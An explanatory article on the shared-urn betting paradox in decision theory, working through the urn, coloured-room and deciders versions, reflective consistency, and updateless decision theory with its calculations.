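# The shared-urn betting paradox: why a plan agreed before the draw conflicts with beliefs updated after it

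## The urn game and its two answers

The shared-urn betting paradox is a problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. A group agrees before a random draw to refuse a certain bet. After the draw, some members have new evidence, and an ordinary calculation with that evidence seems to show that the bet is good. But the group knew in advance that some members would get such evidence, and if those members act on the calculation, the group loses money on average. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, posed the first version in 2009 on the online forum LessWrong, whose readers were still arguing about it well over a decade later.

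Both calculations are short and use only elementary probability. Explaining exactly what goes wrong if one acts on the second is the hard part.

### The rules

The statistician Radford Neal described a version of the game with no exotic setup in *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments* (2023). Twenty people face two urns. The mostly-green urn holds 18 green balls and 2 red ones, and the mostly-red urn holds 2 green balls and 18 red ones. The experimenter picks one urn, each with probability 1/2, and does not tell the players which. Each player then draws a ball at random from that urn and keeps it, hidden from the others. The twenty draws empty the urn, so exactly 18 or exactly 2 players end up with a green ball.

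Everyone who has drawn a green ball (a "green holder") now votes yes or no on a bet for the whole group. The people with red balls don't vote. If every green holder says yes, the group wins $1 for each green ball among the twenty and loses $3 for each red one, and all twenty players share the total equally. If any green holder says no, no money changes hands. The players can discuss strategy beforehand, but they cannot communicate once the draw has begun, and no green holder knows how the others are voting.

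| Urn | Green holders | Group payoff if all of them say yes | Each player's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly-green | 18 | 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = +$12 | +$0.60 |
| Mostly-red | 2 | 2 × $1 − 18 × $3 = −$52 | −$2.60 |

The dollars-per-ball wording is a roundabout way of setting two possible totals, +12 and −52. The LessWrong author dadadarren noted in *The Perspective-based Explanation to the Reflective Inconsistency Paradox* (2024) that the equal split also aligns each player's interest with the group's. Each player's share is always one twentieth of the total, so selfish and public-spirited players rank the outcomes in the same order.

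### Before the draw

The expected value of an option is the average of its possible payoffs, with each payoff weighted by its probability. Suppose the players agree that whoever draws a green ball will say yes. The bet then goes ahead whichever urn the experimenter has picked, and its expected value to the group is

(1/2)(12) + (1/2)(−52) = 6 − 26 = −20.

That is a loss of $20 per game, or $1 a head. A group that played a thousand times on this agreement would expect to end up about $20,000 poorer. If they agree to say no instead, they get zero for certain, which is better. Nobody knows in advance who will draw green, so the agreement has to cover all twenty of them: anyone who draws a green ball refuses. This is the pre-game plan. (The problem treats every dollar as worth the same as every other, so a dislike of risk plays no part in the refusal.)

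### After a green ball

Now one of the players looks at her ball and finds that it is green. Her credence in a claim is the probability she assigns to it given what she knows, and her credence in the mostly-green urn was 1/2 a minute ago. It should now be higher, because a green ball is a much more likely thing to draw from that urn than from the other. Bayes' rule gives the amount. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

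P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E),

where P(H|E) stands for the probability of H given E. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a one-line reason for accepting the rule in his *PHYS771 Lecture 17*: multiply both sides by P(E), and each side is simply the probability that the hypothesis and the evidence hold together.

In the urn game H is "the experimenter picked the mostly-green urn" and E is "I drew a green ball". The chance of drawing green is 18/20 from the mostly-green urn and 2/20 from the mostly-red one. The overall chance of green is therefore (1/2)(18/20) + (1/2)(2/20) = 1/2, and the rule gives

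P(mostly-green | I drew green) = (18/20)(1/2) / (1/2) = 9/10.

In 100 games, the experimenter picks each urn about 50 times. Our player draws green in about 45 of the 50 games with the mostly-green urn and in about 5 of the 50 with the mostly-red urn. So she draws green in about 50 games, and about 45 of those, or nine in ten, are games with the mostly-green urn.

With the new credence she works out the value of the same bet again, still supposing that all the green holders say yes:

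(9/10)(12) + (1/10)(−52) = 10.80 − 5.20 = +5.60.

Only the probabilities assigned to the payoffs have changed. A bet that pays +12 or −52 breaks even when the credence in the favourable urn is 52/64, or 0.8125. The players' shared initial credence of 0.5 is well below that, and the green holder's 0.9 is above it.

Both results are arithmetically correct, and the same 100 games show how. Suppose every green holder always says yes. In the 50 games in which our player draws green, the group wins $12 about 45 times and loses $52 about 5 times, a net gain of $280, or $5.60 per game. In the 50 games in which she draws red, the group wins $12 only about 5 times and loses $52 about 45 times, a net loss of $2,280, or $45.60 per game. Over all 100 games the group loses $2,000, or $20 per game, which is the −20 of the original plan. The +5.60 is a correct average over the games in which one particular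 person holds a green ball. It leaves out the games in which she draws red and has no vote, but still pays her share of the losses when others approve the bet.

### The argument for betting

A green holder who is tempted to abandon the plan can set out her reasons as follows.

1. My credence in the mostly-green urn is 0.9.
2. The other green holders will decide as I do.
3. I want the largest expected payoff for the group.

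Therefore I should say yes.

By premise 2, if she says yes, they all do and the group takes the bet, and if she says no, there is no bet. By premise 1, a bet they all approve is worth +5.60 and no bet is worth nothing. So by premise 3, she should say yes.

Premise 2 is the easiest of these to miss, because people who work through the sum often don't notice they are using it. The sum gives the value of a unanimous yes, but our player has only one vote, so something has to connect her vote to the others. The supposed connection, as dadadarren spelled out, is that everyone with a green ball is in exactly the same situation, so they will all reach the same decision. Premise 3 assumes very little, given the equal split. Premise 1 follows from Bayes' rule, and most people who meet the problem accept it without questioning it.

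The planners could make the same argument before the draw. They too assumed that all the green holders would act alike, since they were agreeing on a rule for everyone, and they too wanted the largest payoff for the group. Only the credence differs, 0.5 for them and 0.9 for her. The update from 0.5 to 0.9 is therefore the obvious candidate for the source of the conflict, although most people would be very reluctant to give up Bayes' rule.

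Every green holder can also make this argument, whichever urn is in play. If the experimenter picked the mostly-green urn, eighteen people make it, and their votes earn the group $12. If the experimenter picked the mostly-red urn, two people make it, with the same credence of 0.9. Those two reason correctly and are just unlucky in their evidence, but theirs are the only votes, so the group loses $52.

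### Copies in coloured rooms

*Outlawing Anthropics: An Updateless Dilemma*, Yudkowsky's original version of the problem, uses colored rooms instead of urns. LessWrong dates the post 8 September 2009 and lists it under *Anthropics*, which the forum's editors describe as the study of what we can infer about the world from the fact that we make observations of a given kind at all. The problem uses the 256th binary digit of pi as a coin flip. The digit is already fixed, but the person in the story has never looked it up. The person goes to sleep, and if the digit is 1 (heads), the experimenter makes twenty copies of them and puts 18 in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. If it is 0 (tails), 2 copies go into green rooms and 18 into red. The person then wakes up in a green room.

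Yudkowsky saw only two tenable answers to how confident this person should now be in heads, 50% and 90%. He supposed that the person answers 90%, and then offered a bet. The experimenter will ask all the copies in green rooms whether to give $1 to every copy in a green room and take $3 from every copy in a red room, and will do so if they all say yes. The person cares about all the copies, and each dollar stands for one unit of whatever the person values. As in the urn game, the bet's expected value is +$5.60 when the person calculates it after waking in a green room, and −$20 when the person calculates it before going to sleep.

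He first suspected that the trouble lay in the headcount. A copy in a green room seems to count its green-room companions twice over, once when it infers from its own green walls that there are probably many of them, and again when it adds up the dollars that each of them would receive. To test this he built a version in which nothing depends on the number of copies. The person is replaced by an agent that wants only for there to be more paperclips in the world. The bet creates one paperclip if the digit came up heads and destroys three if it came up tails. After waking in a green room, the agent values the bet at

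(0.9)(1) + (0.1)(−3) = +0.6 paperclips,

while before the experiment it was worth

(0.5)(1) + (0.5)(−3) = −1 paperclip.

The conflict remains in this version even though no copy personally gains or loses anything, so neither selfishness nor concern for one's companions can explain it. Yudkowsky took the conflict as a reason not to update on this kind of evidence at all.

The copies made this conclusion easier to accept. Anthropic puzzles are notoriously hard to reason about, and someone who already distrusts probabilities about which copy they are may not mind giving them up. In the discussion of the post, however, a reader called Psy-Kosh asked whether the problem was anthropic at all, and proposed a version with twenty ordinary people who can discuss strategy beforehand. One bucket holds 18 green marbles and 2 red ones, another holds 2 green and 18 red, and the coin decides which bucket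 they draw from. Everyone who draws green then votes on the same bet. The numbers are unchanged, so any argument Yudkowsky had against updating now applied to updating on the colour of a marble, which is an ordinary use of Bayes' rule. Yudkowsky added a note to his post saying that Psy-Kosh had converted the puzzle into a non-anthropic one.

Yudkowsky's story converts easily into an urn game partly because it has twenty copies however the coin lands, and the coin affects only the colours of their rooms. Twenty people with marbles can therefore replace the copies one for one. In some other anthropic puzzles, the coin determines how many people exist. Aaronson's lecture describes one from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which God creates two people if a coin lands heads and only one if it lands tails.

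The voting rule cannot be varied so freely, and the exchange over Psy-Kosh's proposal had to clear this up. Suppose the experimenter asked just one of the twenty, picked at random, and called off the bet if that person turned out to hold a red marble. The plan "say yes if you are asked and hold green" would then be worth

(1/2)(18/20)(12) + (1/2)(2/20)(−52) = 5.40 − 2.60 = +2.80

before the draw, and the bet would be worth +5.60 to a person who was asked and did hold green. Planner and player both favour the bet, and there is no paradox. With the mostly-red bucket in play, the experimenter would nearly always land on someone with a red marble, and the ruinous bet would lapse. Psy-Kosh's rule gives no such protection, because it puts the question to everyone who drew green, and even the mostly-red bucket supplies two of them.

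### Nine deciders or one

A later restatement on LessWrong simplified Psy-Kosh's problem further. Ten people who want to save children in Africa sit in separate rooms, and the experimenter flips a fair coin. On heads, one of the ten, picked at random, becomes a "decider". On tails, nine of them do. The experimenter tells each person whether they are a decider, but says nothing about the others. Every decider must then say "yea" or "nay". The answers determine how much the experimenter donates to a charity, VillageReach. If all the deciders say yea, it receives $1,000 on tails and $100 on heads. If they all say nay, it receives $700 either way. If they disagree, it receives nothing.

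Before the flip, a joint promise to say yea is worth (1/2)(1,000) + (1/2)(100) = $550, and a joint promise to say nay is worth $700, so the ten should agree on nay. Then one of them learns that she is a decider. She had a 9/10 chance of being a decider if the coin landed tails and a 1/10 chance if it landed heads, so her credence in tails rises from 0.5 to 0.9, just as drawing a green ball raises the credence in the mostly-green urn. Yea now seems to be worth (0.9)(1,000) + (0.1)(100) = $910, well above the $700 for nay.

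Here nobody can lose money, and the whole payoff goes to people outside the game, so how the players divide their winnings cannot explain the result. The figures also differ in the same way as before. For a person who is not a decider, the credence in tails drops to 0.1, and a unanimous yea from the deciders is worth only (0.1)(1,000) + (0.9)(100) = $190. Each of the ten players has an even chance of being a decider, so the planners' figure is the average of $910 and $190, which is $550.

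The restatement's author held that only one of the two answers can be correct, and that a solver who defends nay can't just cite the principle that people should keep to their plans. The solver must also find the error in the calculation that leads to $910.

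## What reflective consistency requires

It can be rational to abandon a plan, as when someone who has planned a picnic wakes to heavy rain and stays at home. The urn game is different because the players foresaw the green balls and made their plan for exactly that case. Anyone who uses the plan to object to the later calculation has to explain why this difference matters and whether the error lies in the green holder's credence, her choice, or her method of choosing.

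### Changed credences, abandoned plans, unwanted methods

The credence is in order. Before the draw each player knows that she will soon assign the mostly-green urn either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability, and the average of these is

(1/2)(0.9) + (1/2)(0.1) = 0.5,

which is her credence already. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a "reflection principle" that demands this kind of agreement: on the supposition that her later credence in a claim will be r, a person should assign the claim r now. A player who expected to end up at 0.9 whatever colour she drew would violate it. Ours doesn't.

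Abandoning the plan is harder to defend. A decision-maker is dynamically inconsistent if she prefers one act when planning for a later occasion but prefers a different act when the occasion arrives, even though the plan covered everything that has happened since. The LessWrong wiki page *Updateless Decision Theory* describes this as having conflicting desires over time, and mentions people who keep snoozing their alarms.

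In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) adapted an example from the economist Maurice Allais. At noon somebody rolls a hundred-sided die, and the game continues only if it shows 34 or less. If it does, a switch determines the prize at 12:05. Setting Y pays $2,400 for certain, while setting X pays $2,500 with probability 33/34 and otherwise nothing. Many people prefer X before noon, when they compare 33 chances in 100 of the larger prize with 34 chances in 100 of the smaller, but prefer Y once they know that the game is continuing. If the switch starts at Y, such a person will pay a penny before noon to move it to X and, if the game continues, another penny after noon to move it back. She has then spent two cents to leave the switch where it started. She did learn at noon that the game would continue, but the switch had no effect otherwise, so her first choice was already a choice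 about that case.

Yudkowsky then moved from single choices to the methods that produce them. He calls a method of deciding reflectively inconsistent if someone who uses it "wishes she possessed a different decision algorithm". This holds even if she cannot change her method. A method is therefore reflectively consistent if its user, looking ahead, would not want to replace it or bind its later choices.

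Every dynamically inconsistent agent is also reflectively inconsistent, because she wishes that her future method would produce a different choice. But an agent can be reflectively inconsistent without being dynamically inconsistent, and the standard example is Newcomb's problem. The agent can take a closed box alone or take both it and an open box that holds $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it foresaw that she would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. An agent who follows causal decision theory chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. She takes both boxes, since nothing she does now can change what is in the closed one. Her ranking of the prizes never changes, so causal theorists can deny that she is dynamically inconsistent. But if she thinks about the problem before the predictor examines her, she will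 want to change her method, because the change would cause the predictor to put the million in the box. Yudkowsky admitted that he knew of no general formal way to compare decision methods, so one can demonstrate reflective inconsistency only for particular problems.

*Outlawing Anthropics* calls the reversal in the coloured rooms a dynamic inconsistency. The term fits that case easily because every copy remembers being the one person who made the plan. With twenty ordinary people, it still fits each green holder individually, because before the draw she wanted green holders to say no and now she wants them to say yes.

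### Paying for a restraint

Suppose that the twenty players expect every green holder to act on the +$5.60. They then expect the group to lose $20, so before the draw they would pay anything up to $20 between them for a device that turns every green holder's vote into a no. If the device costs $5, they finish the game $5 poorer for certain. A second group, with the same aims and the same information, whose members simply say no, finishes with nothing lost. (The $5 is an invented price, and the rest is arithmetic.)

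This is the self-modification argument applied to people. The philosopher Edward McClennen, whose work Yudkowsky discusses, observed that people who foresee their own reversals can restrain themselves in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. McClennen argued that a resolute person, who carries out the plan without a restraint, does better because restraints use up resources. Yudkowsky added that it would be better still to use a method that gives the same answer when the plan is made and when it is carried out, because then no resolve is needed.

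His 2009 post had concluded that a decision-maker who updates on anthropic evidence will modify itself to stop doing so. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, went further in the forum discussions and blamed Bayesian updating in general. He thought his theory removed the inconsistency from problems with one agent, but was unsure how it would behave in games with several players. The wiki page also presents the theory as a cure for dynamic inconsistency, and describes the standard theories as dynamically inconsistent in counterfactual mugging, a puzzle about whether to pay after losing a coin toss.

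Showing that planners would pay to prevent a choice does not show that the choice is irrational. Yudkowsky himself supplied a case where the inference fails. A superintelligence offers a parent two boxes, A with $1,000 and B with $2,000, and threatens to kill the parent's daughter unless the parent chooses by alphabetical order. The superintelligence can read thoughts, so picking A after weighing the consequences would not satisfy it. A parent able to rewrite their own mind would make themselves choose alphabetically in this case, but nobody would conclude that alphabetical order is the more rational way to choose.

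He therefore restricted the test to problems he considered fair. In a "decision-determined" problem, the outcome depends only on the choices the agent makes, or is disposed to make, and not on how the agent arrives at them. He argued that Newcomb's problem qualifies because the predictor cares only about which boxes the agent will take. The urn game qualifies more easily, since it has no predictor and the experimenter pays out on the votes alone. So the green holder who says yes cannot object that the game unfairly penalizes her way of reasoning.

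Failing the test can count against a method, but passing it proves rather little, because more than one method can pass. Yudkowsky remarked in a footnote that an agent who always picks the alphabetically first option will pick "alphabetical" again when choosing among decision methods. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* makes a similar point about serious candidates. Updateless decision theory and "son of CDT", the method that a causal decision theorist would adopt by rewriting herself, both seem to be reflectively consistent, in different ways.

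Even the negative verdict is open to dispute. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who imagined a committed causal theorist named Rachel facing a Newcomb problem. Rachel takes the extra $1,000 and misses the million. Her friend Irene, who refused the $1,000 and became rich, asks whether Rachel wishes she were like her. Rachel says she does, because she would have liked to face Irene's options, but she maintains that taking the $1,000 was right given the options she did face. Joyce and Yudkowsky agree about what Rachel wishes but disagree about whether the wish discredits her choice. Calling her "inconsistent" doesn't settle that disagreement.

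### Later choices and later evidence

Some philosophers reject any demand for consistency over time. Hedden argued in *Time-slice rationality* that, for judging rationality, two moments in one person's life are related in much the same way as moments in the lives of two different people. Lenman's *Reasons without Humans*, a review of Hedden's book on the subject, sets out the book's two central claims, that every requirement of rationality concerns a single time and that a person's beliefs about her own attitudes at other times have the same role as her beliefs about other people's attitudes. Hedden's earlier *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012) attacked arguments that infer irrational preferences or beliefs from a losing series of choices. The story of the two pennies is an argument of this kind.

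DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, used this view to argue against updateless decision theory. On this view, the person who plans and the person who later acts are separate decision-makers who happen to share most of their values. If the planner can bind the later self, and gains by it, the planner should. But merely intending that the later self do something no more obliges her to do it than one person's approval of a social norm obliges everyone else. She is choosing only her present act, not a sequence of acts, and she should choose it by the evidence she has. One can reply that she is really choosing a policy, and that the planned policy is the best. DiGiovanni answers that it is best only by the earlier probabilities, which the later self no longer holds, so the reply assumes its conclusion.

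DiGiovanni also responds to the objection about wasted money. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had considered a traveller stranded in a desert, whom a driver will rescue only if the driver foresees being paid in town. The traveller would gladly set up a bomb to punish non-payment, so Carlsmith asked why the traveller shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni thinks this is like asking why the traveller's mother, when she meets the pair safely in town, doesn't burn $5 because a harmless driver demands it. She values the traveller's life as much as the traveller does, but burning the money can no longer help to save it.

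The comparison fits the urn game badly, because the rescue is over when the question of payment arises, whereas the group's $52 is still at risk when the green holders vote, and their votes will lose it. The general claim still holds, however. If a green holder's evidence really makes yes the better vote, an earlier wish that she vote no is not by itself a reason against voting yes.

The same view also weakens the case for yes, though this is less often noticed. The $5.60 is the value of a unanimous yes, and a green holder who isn't choosing a sequence of acts over time isn't choosing everybody's vote either. She can't consistently dismiss the plan because it involves other people's choices and then value her own vote as if it decided all of them.

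Schwarz (2021), in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, uses a puzzle from the philosopher Arif Ahmed to show how much depends on what a person controls. An agent faces a Newcomb problem in which the open box is empty and the closed box holds $100 if the predictor foresaw that she would take only that box. After choosing, but before seeing what the closed box holds, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. If she takes only the closed box, confident that the predictor foresaw it, and then bets that the prediction was right, she expects $125. With the same $100 in the box, taking both boxes and betting that the prediction was wrong would have brought her $175. She can know all this and still be unable to do better, because she cannot fix her later bet when she chooses boxes, and by the time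 she bets she has already chosen them.

A planner who compares whole sequences assumes control over both acts. Schwarz concludes that the rule "never do what you know to be worse than some alternative" holds for a single choice but not for a series of them. He calls extending the rule to groups "clearly indefensible". In a prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by defecting, but both would do better if they both cooperated. Two people who both defect therefore know of a better outcome that neither can bring about alone.

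In the later post *Dynamic rationality*, Schwarz reports that most philosophers seem to think rationality about belief concerns one moment at a time, a view he finds extremely implausible. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that a person should sometimes keep a belief that earlier evidence supported even if her later evidence no longer does. But the dispute makes no difference to the green holder's credence. She gets 0.9 whether she updates her earlier 0.5 or starts afresh from everything she now knows, including the rules of the game and the colour of her ball.

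### A single voter keeps to the plan

Updating beliefs does not normally disrupt the plans of people who act alone, so updating by itself is not enough to cause the conflict. Weinstein (2012) counts dynamic consistency among the advantages of Bayesian inference, and in the setting he studies it amounts to immunity from sets of bets that are certain to lose money. Galanis (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs*, also treats dynamic consistency as compatible with expected-utility preferences and Bayesian updating.

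The reason is visible in the sum. Let a policy be a rule that fixes an act for every observation the person might make. Before she observes anything, its value is

P(observation 1) × (value of the act for observation 1, given observation 1) + P(observation 2) × (value of the act for observation 2, given observation 2) + ...

and so on through all the observations. Each act appears in one term only. To make the total as large as possible, the planner picks for each observation the act with the highest expected value given that observation. This is also the act that the person will pick if she waits, updates by Bayes' rule and maximises then. In the game with the switch, the roll at noon merely multiplies the value of both settings by 34/100, so it cannot reverse the order in which an expected-value maximiser ranks them.

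The argument works only if her values stay the same and she updates by Bayes' rule. The act that the policy assigns to one observation must also not affect the payoff in cases where she observes something else. People seldom state this last condition because it usually holds.

We can put a single voter into the urn game to see this working. Suppose the experimenter announces before the draw that only one named player, Ann, has a vote, and that there will be no bet if her ball is red. The odds and payoffs are otherwise unchanged. If Ann draws green, the bet is worth +5.60, as before. If she draws red, nothing happens. The policy "yes if green" is therefore worth

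(1/2)(5.60) + (1/2)(0) = +2.80

before the draw, as it was when the experimenter asked one player picked at random, while "no" is worth zero. Ann the planner wants Ann the green holder to say yes, and she will. Her credence moves from 0.5 to 0.9 exactly as it does in the original game, the same +5.60 appears, and there is no conflict. So neither the update nor the size of the payoffs can produce the paradox unaided.

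### The red-ball cases

Now give all the green holders their votes back, and suppose that they all follow the policy "yes if green". The law of total expectation states that an overall average equals the averages within separate cases, each weighted by the probability of that case. For Ann the cases are the two colours of her own ball, and the count of 100 games has already given their averages: +5.60 if it is green and −45.60 if it is red. Over both colours the policy is therefore worth

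(1/2)(5.60) + (1/2)(−45.60) = −20,

which is the planners' figure. The arithmetic for the two sets of voting rules looks like this:

| Who votes, under "yes if green" | Group payoff if Ann's ball is green | Group payoff if Ann's ball is red | Value before the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann alone | +5.60 | 0 | +2.80 |
| Every green holder | +5.60 | −45.60 | −20 |

The two cases differ only in the column for a red ball. When Ann is the only voter, her red ball cancels the bet. In the twenty-player game it removes only her own vote, and the players with green balls still bet the group's money under the rule she agreed to. Because several people with different information carry out one policy, the act it assigns to green now affects what happens when Ann sees red, so the condition behind the single-decider result fails.

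The same division holds for each of the other nineteen players, and the voting rule makes it worse than it appears to any one player. If the urn is mostly red, the eighteen people with red balls would each value the bet at −$45.60 but have no vote.

The conflict depends on each player seeing only her own ball. If the players could show one another their balls before voting, they would know which urn they had and would take the bet only when it was sure to win. This plan would be worth (1/2)(12) = +$6 before the draw, and nobody would want to abandon it after seeing the balls. When the balls stay private, a green holder has to act on one ball, from which she learns that she is not in a red-ball case. To refuse the bet for the planners' reason, she would have to keep counting losses from cases she now knows are ruled out.

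## Updateless decision theory: choosing a policy instead of an act

A green holder who follows updateless decision theory (UDT) still counts the losses from the red-ball cases. She works out which policy had the best prospects before anybody drew and casts the vote it assigns to a green ball, rather than the vote with the best prospects now that she has seen her ball. Supporters of the theory attribute the paradox to updating on what one sees and then choosing by the updated probabilities. Someone who never chooses that way gives the same answer to the bet before and after the draw.

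### The calculation

The procedure has four steps.

1. List the observations the decision-maker might make, and the acts open to her after each.
2. List the policies, each of which assigns one act to every observation.
3. For each policy, work out what would happen in every possible world if she followed it, and average the results using her prior probabilities, the ones she had before observing anything.
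4. Pick the policy with the highest average, and carry out the act it assigns to whatever she in fact observes.

Write P(w) for the prior probability of world w, o(w, π) for the outcome in that world if she follows policy π, and U for her utility, a number that measures how much she values an outcome. She picks the policy with the largest

EU(π) = Σ P(w) × U(o(w, π)),

where the sum runs over all the possible worlds. Her observation does not appear in the formula. It matters only in step 4, where it determines which part of the policy she carries out.

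| Game | Policy | Expected utility under the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Urn game | Yes if green | (1/2)(12) + (1/2)(−52) = −20 |
| Urn game | No if green | 0 |
| Deciders game | Yea if a decider | (1/2)(1,000) + (1/2)(100) = 550 |
| Deciders game | Nay if a decider | 700 |

These are the calculations the planners made before the draw. The person who drew a green ball repeats them after seeing it and refuses the bet, and the decider says "nay".

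The twenty players could also give different people different instructions, but in the urn game no such plan has an expected payoff above zero. Suppose some named players refuse if they hold green and the rest accept. The bet then goes ahead only if all the named players have drawn red, which is at least as likely with the mostly-red urn as with the mostly-green one. So the group would lose $52 at least as often as it won $12.

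*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009), the original statement of the theory, treats the decision-maker as a program, S, that receives an input containing all its memories and sensory data and returns an output. The world is a larger program that runs S, perhaps in several places. If S returns "no" on the input "green", it does so wherever the world runs it on that input, and so does any logically equivalent program. If the green holders in the urn game all decide by the same method, there is only one output to choose, and it fixes all their votes, whether there are two green holders or eighteen. This does not require one player's vote to cause the others.

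Dai left large gaps. The program needs a way to evaluate the consequences of each possible output, and he simply assumed a "mathematical intuition" module that could do this. Somebody also has to translate human preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out the formulas for two versions. Let M stand for the probabilities that the intuition module supplies, and E for a complete history of what the world programs do. The original version, UDT1, takes the input X that has arrived and finds the output Y with the largest

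Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over all the histories E. Dai's improved version, UDT1.1, finds the whole input-output mapping f with the largest

Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

and then returns f(X). This calculation does not depend on the input, so the program could do it once and look up its answers afterwards.

The change matters when different observations call for coordinated acts. For example, suppose one player sees the number 1, another sees the number 2, and they win a prize only if they name different colours. A player who chooses only her answer to "1" has to guess which answer goes with "2", whereas choosing a whole mapping lets her settle on "red for 1, blue for 2". In the urn game only one observation leads to a vote, so the two versions give the same result.

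If her prior and utilities stay fixed, a UDT1.1 player makes the same calculation during planning and at the vote, so she can't reverse her decision in between. It is harder to prove that she would also want her successors to keep using UDT. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies the conditions under which agents keep their properties over time and sketches some basic results for several versions of UDT.

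### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* supplied the standard test case for UDT. A reliable predictor called Omega flips a fair coin. In the version Dai worked through, Omega asks the agent for $100 if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega pays her $10,000 only if it predicts that she would have paid the $100 on heads. The coin has landed heads, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

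An agent who updates on heads sees that paying would only lose her $100, so she refuses. An agent who follows UDT compares the policies of paying and refusing. Suppose she starts with $100 and Omega never errs. Paying then has an expected value of (1/2)(0) + (1/2)(10,100) = $5,050, while refusing leaves her with $100 however the coin lands, so she pays.

Paying can be the better policy even if Omega's predictions are far from perfect. Before the flip, the policy of paying costs an expected $50. Each percentage point it adds to the probability of a favourable prediction is worth (1/2)(0.01)(10,000) = $50, so paying is the better policy if it raises that probability by more than one point.

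The LessWrong author Benja connected this case with the urn game in *SUDT*, a post on a "simple updateless decision theory". SUDT keeps the four steps but leaves out the programs. Benja intended it as a toy theory for modelling anthropic problems, not a replacement for UDT, and applied it to three games that use the same coin, which has a 1/1,000 chance of landing heads.

In the first game, the coin has landed heads, and Omega asks the agent to say "H" or "T". Saying H will lead to a wonderful outcome, while saying T will lead to disaster. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have produced the wonderful outcome if it predicted that she would say T on heads, and the disaster if it predicted H. The policy of saying H therefore succeeds with probability 1/1,000, and the policy of saying T with probability 999/1,000. SUDT selects T, even though the agent knows that saying T will now lead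 to disaster.

The second game is a version of Psy-Kosh's problem, and it has no need of a predictor. A million people sit in separate rooms. On heads Omega questions all of them, and the outcome is good if they all say H. On tails it questions one person at random, and the outcome is good if that person says T. Consider somebody whom Omega questions. The prior odds are 999 to 1 against heads, but Omega was certain to question her on heads and had one chance in a million of picking her on tails. Her odds are now about 1,000 to 1 in favour of heads. If she expects the others to reason as she does, H looks like the safe answer. But if everybody is disposed to say H, the outcome is good only one time in a thousand. If k of the million are disposed to say T, and k is at least 1, the probability of the good outcome is

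(999/1,000) × (k/1,000,000),

which is greatest when all of them are. The third game is a version of Yudkowsky's coloured rooms, and SUDT treats it exactly like the first.

In the mugging, the agent says T for the sake of a tails world that her observation has excluded. In the million-person game, she says T mostly for the sake of tails worlds in which Omega questioned somebody else, which her observation has also excluded. Tails still has a small probability, so Benja named the game the "probably counterfactual mugging". The urn game has the same structure. By refusing, a green holder gives up the $5.60 expected gain calculated from her updated beliefs, but her policy protects the group in games where her own ball would have been red.

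The parallel can count against UDT as easily as for it. It gives anyone who is certain that the green holder should refuse a reason to pay Omega. But someone who finds it absurd to pay Omega may conclude that something other than UDT explains the refusal, such as the fact that players who update can also have good reason to keep to the plan.

### Armstrong's linkings

All these calculations for groups depend on the assumption that the players act alike. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, tried to specify when agents may assume this. He defines a "linking" between two agents as a restriction on the joint decisions they could reach, for example "we will both decide the same way". A linking is self-confirming if believing it leads the agents to decisions that make it true.

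Two identical agents play a prisoner's dilemma. If both believe they will decide alike, each concludes that the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Both therefore cooperate, which makes the belief true. If both believe they will decide in opposite ways, each concludes that the other will cooperate if she defects. Both therefore defect, which makes the belief false.

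An agent who follows anthropic decision theory makes the self-confirming assumption that her decision is linked to that of any agent who would assume the same. Given this link, she maximises expected utility using the probabilities of an outsider who takes no part in the experiment. Armstrong describes the theory as the anthropic version of updateless decision theory.

In the urn game, the natural linking is "all green holders vote alike". If they all adopt it and use the outsider's probability of 1/2, each compares −20 with 0 and votes no, so the linking holds. It would also hold if they all used 0.9, because each would then compare +5.60 with 0 and vote yes. The linking gives a green holder a reason to treat her vote as everyone's vote, but it doesn't determine which probability she should use. She votes no entirely because of the other half of the definition, the outsider's probabilities.

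Armstrong recommends his theory for the gains it allows, without claiming it is the ideal account of rational choice. He notes that causal decision theory also fits the scheme, since its users in effect adopt the linking "the others will choose as if we were independent". Agents who differ from one another may have several linkings to choose from and may disagree about which to adopt. Armstrong sets this bargaining problem aside, and it hardly arises for twenty players with equal shares.

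### What becomes of the 0.9

Despite the theory's name, a person following updateless decision theory can still update their credence after seeing a green ball, as long as they don't use the updated credence to choose what to do.

*Towards a New Decision Theory* gives an example in which a UDT program makes the same predictions as Bayes' rule. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each ball is drawn, the program must state the probability that it will be red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears. The program chooses the function from past draws to predictions that has the best average score over all possible orders of the balls. Like Bayes' rule, this function always returns the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball has been drawn.

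The same thing happens with the shared urn. Suppose that each green holder, besides voting, writes down a probability x that the urn is mostly green. She receives a personal score of ln x if it is and ln(1 − x) if it isn't. Before the draw, the policy "write x if green" is worth

(1/2)(18/20) ln x + (1/2)(2/20) ln(1 − x) = 0.45 ln x + 0.05 ln(1 − x)

to her. This is largest where 0.45/x = 0.05/(1 − x), which gives x = 0.9. So a UDT player writes 0.9 on her slip and votes no on the bet.

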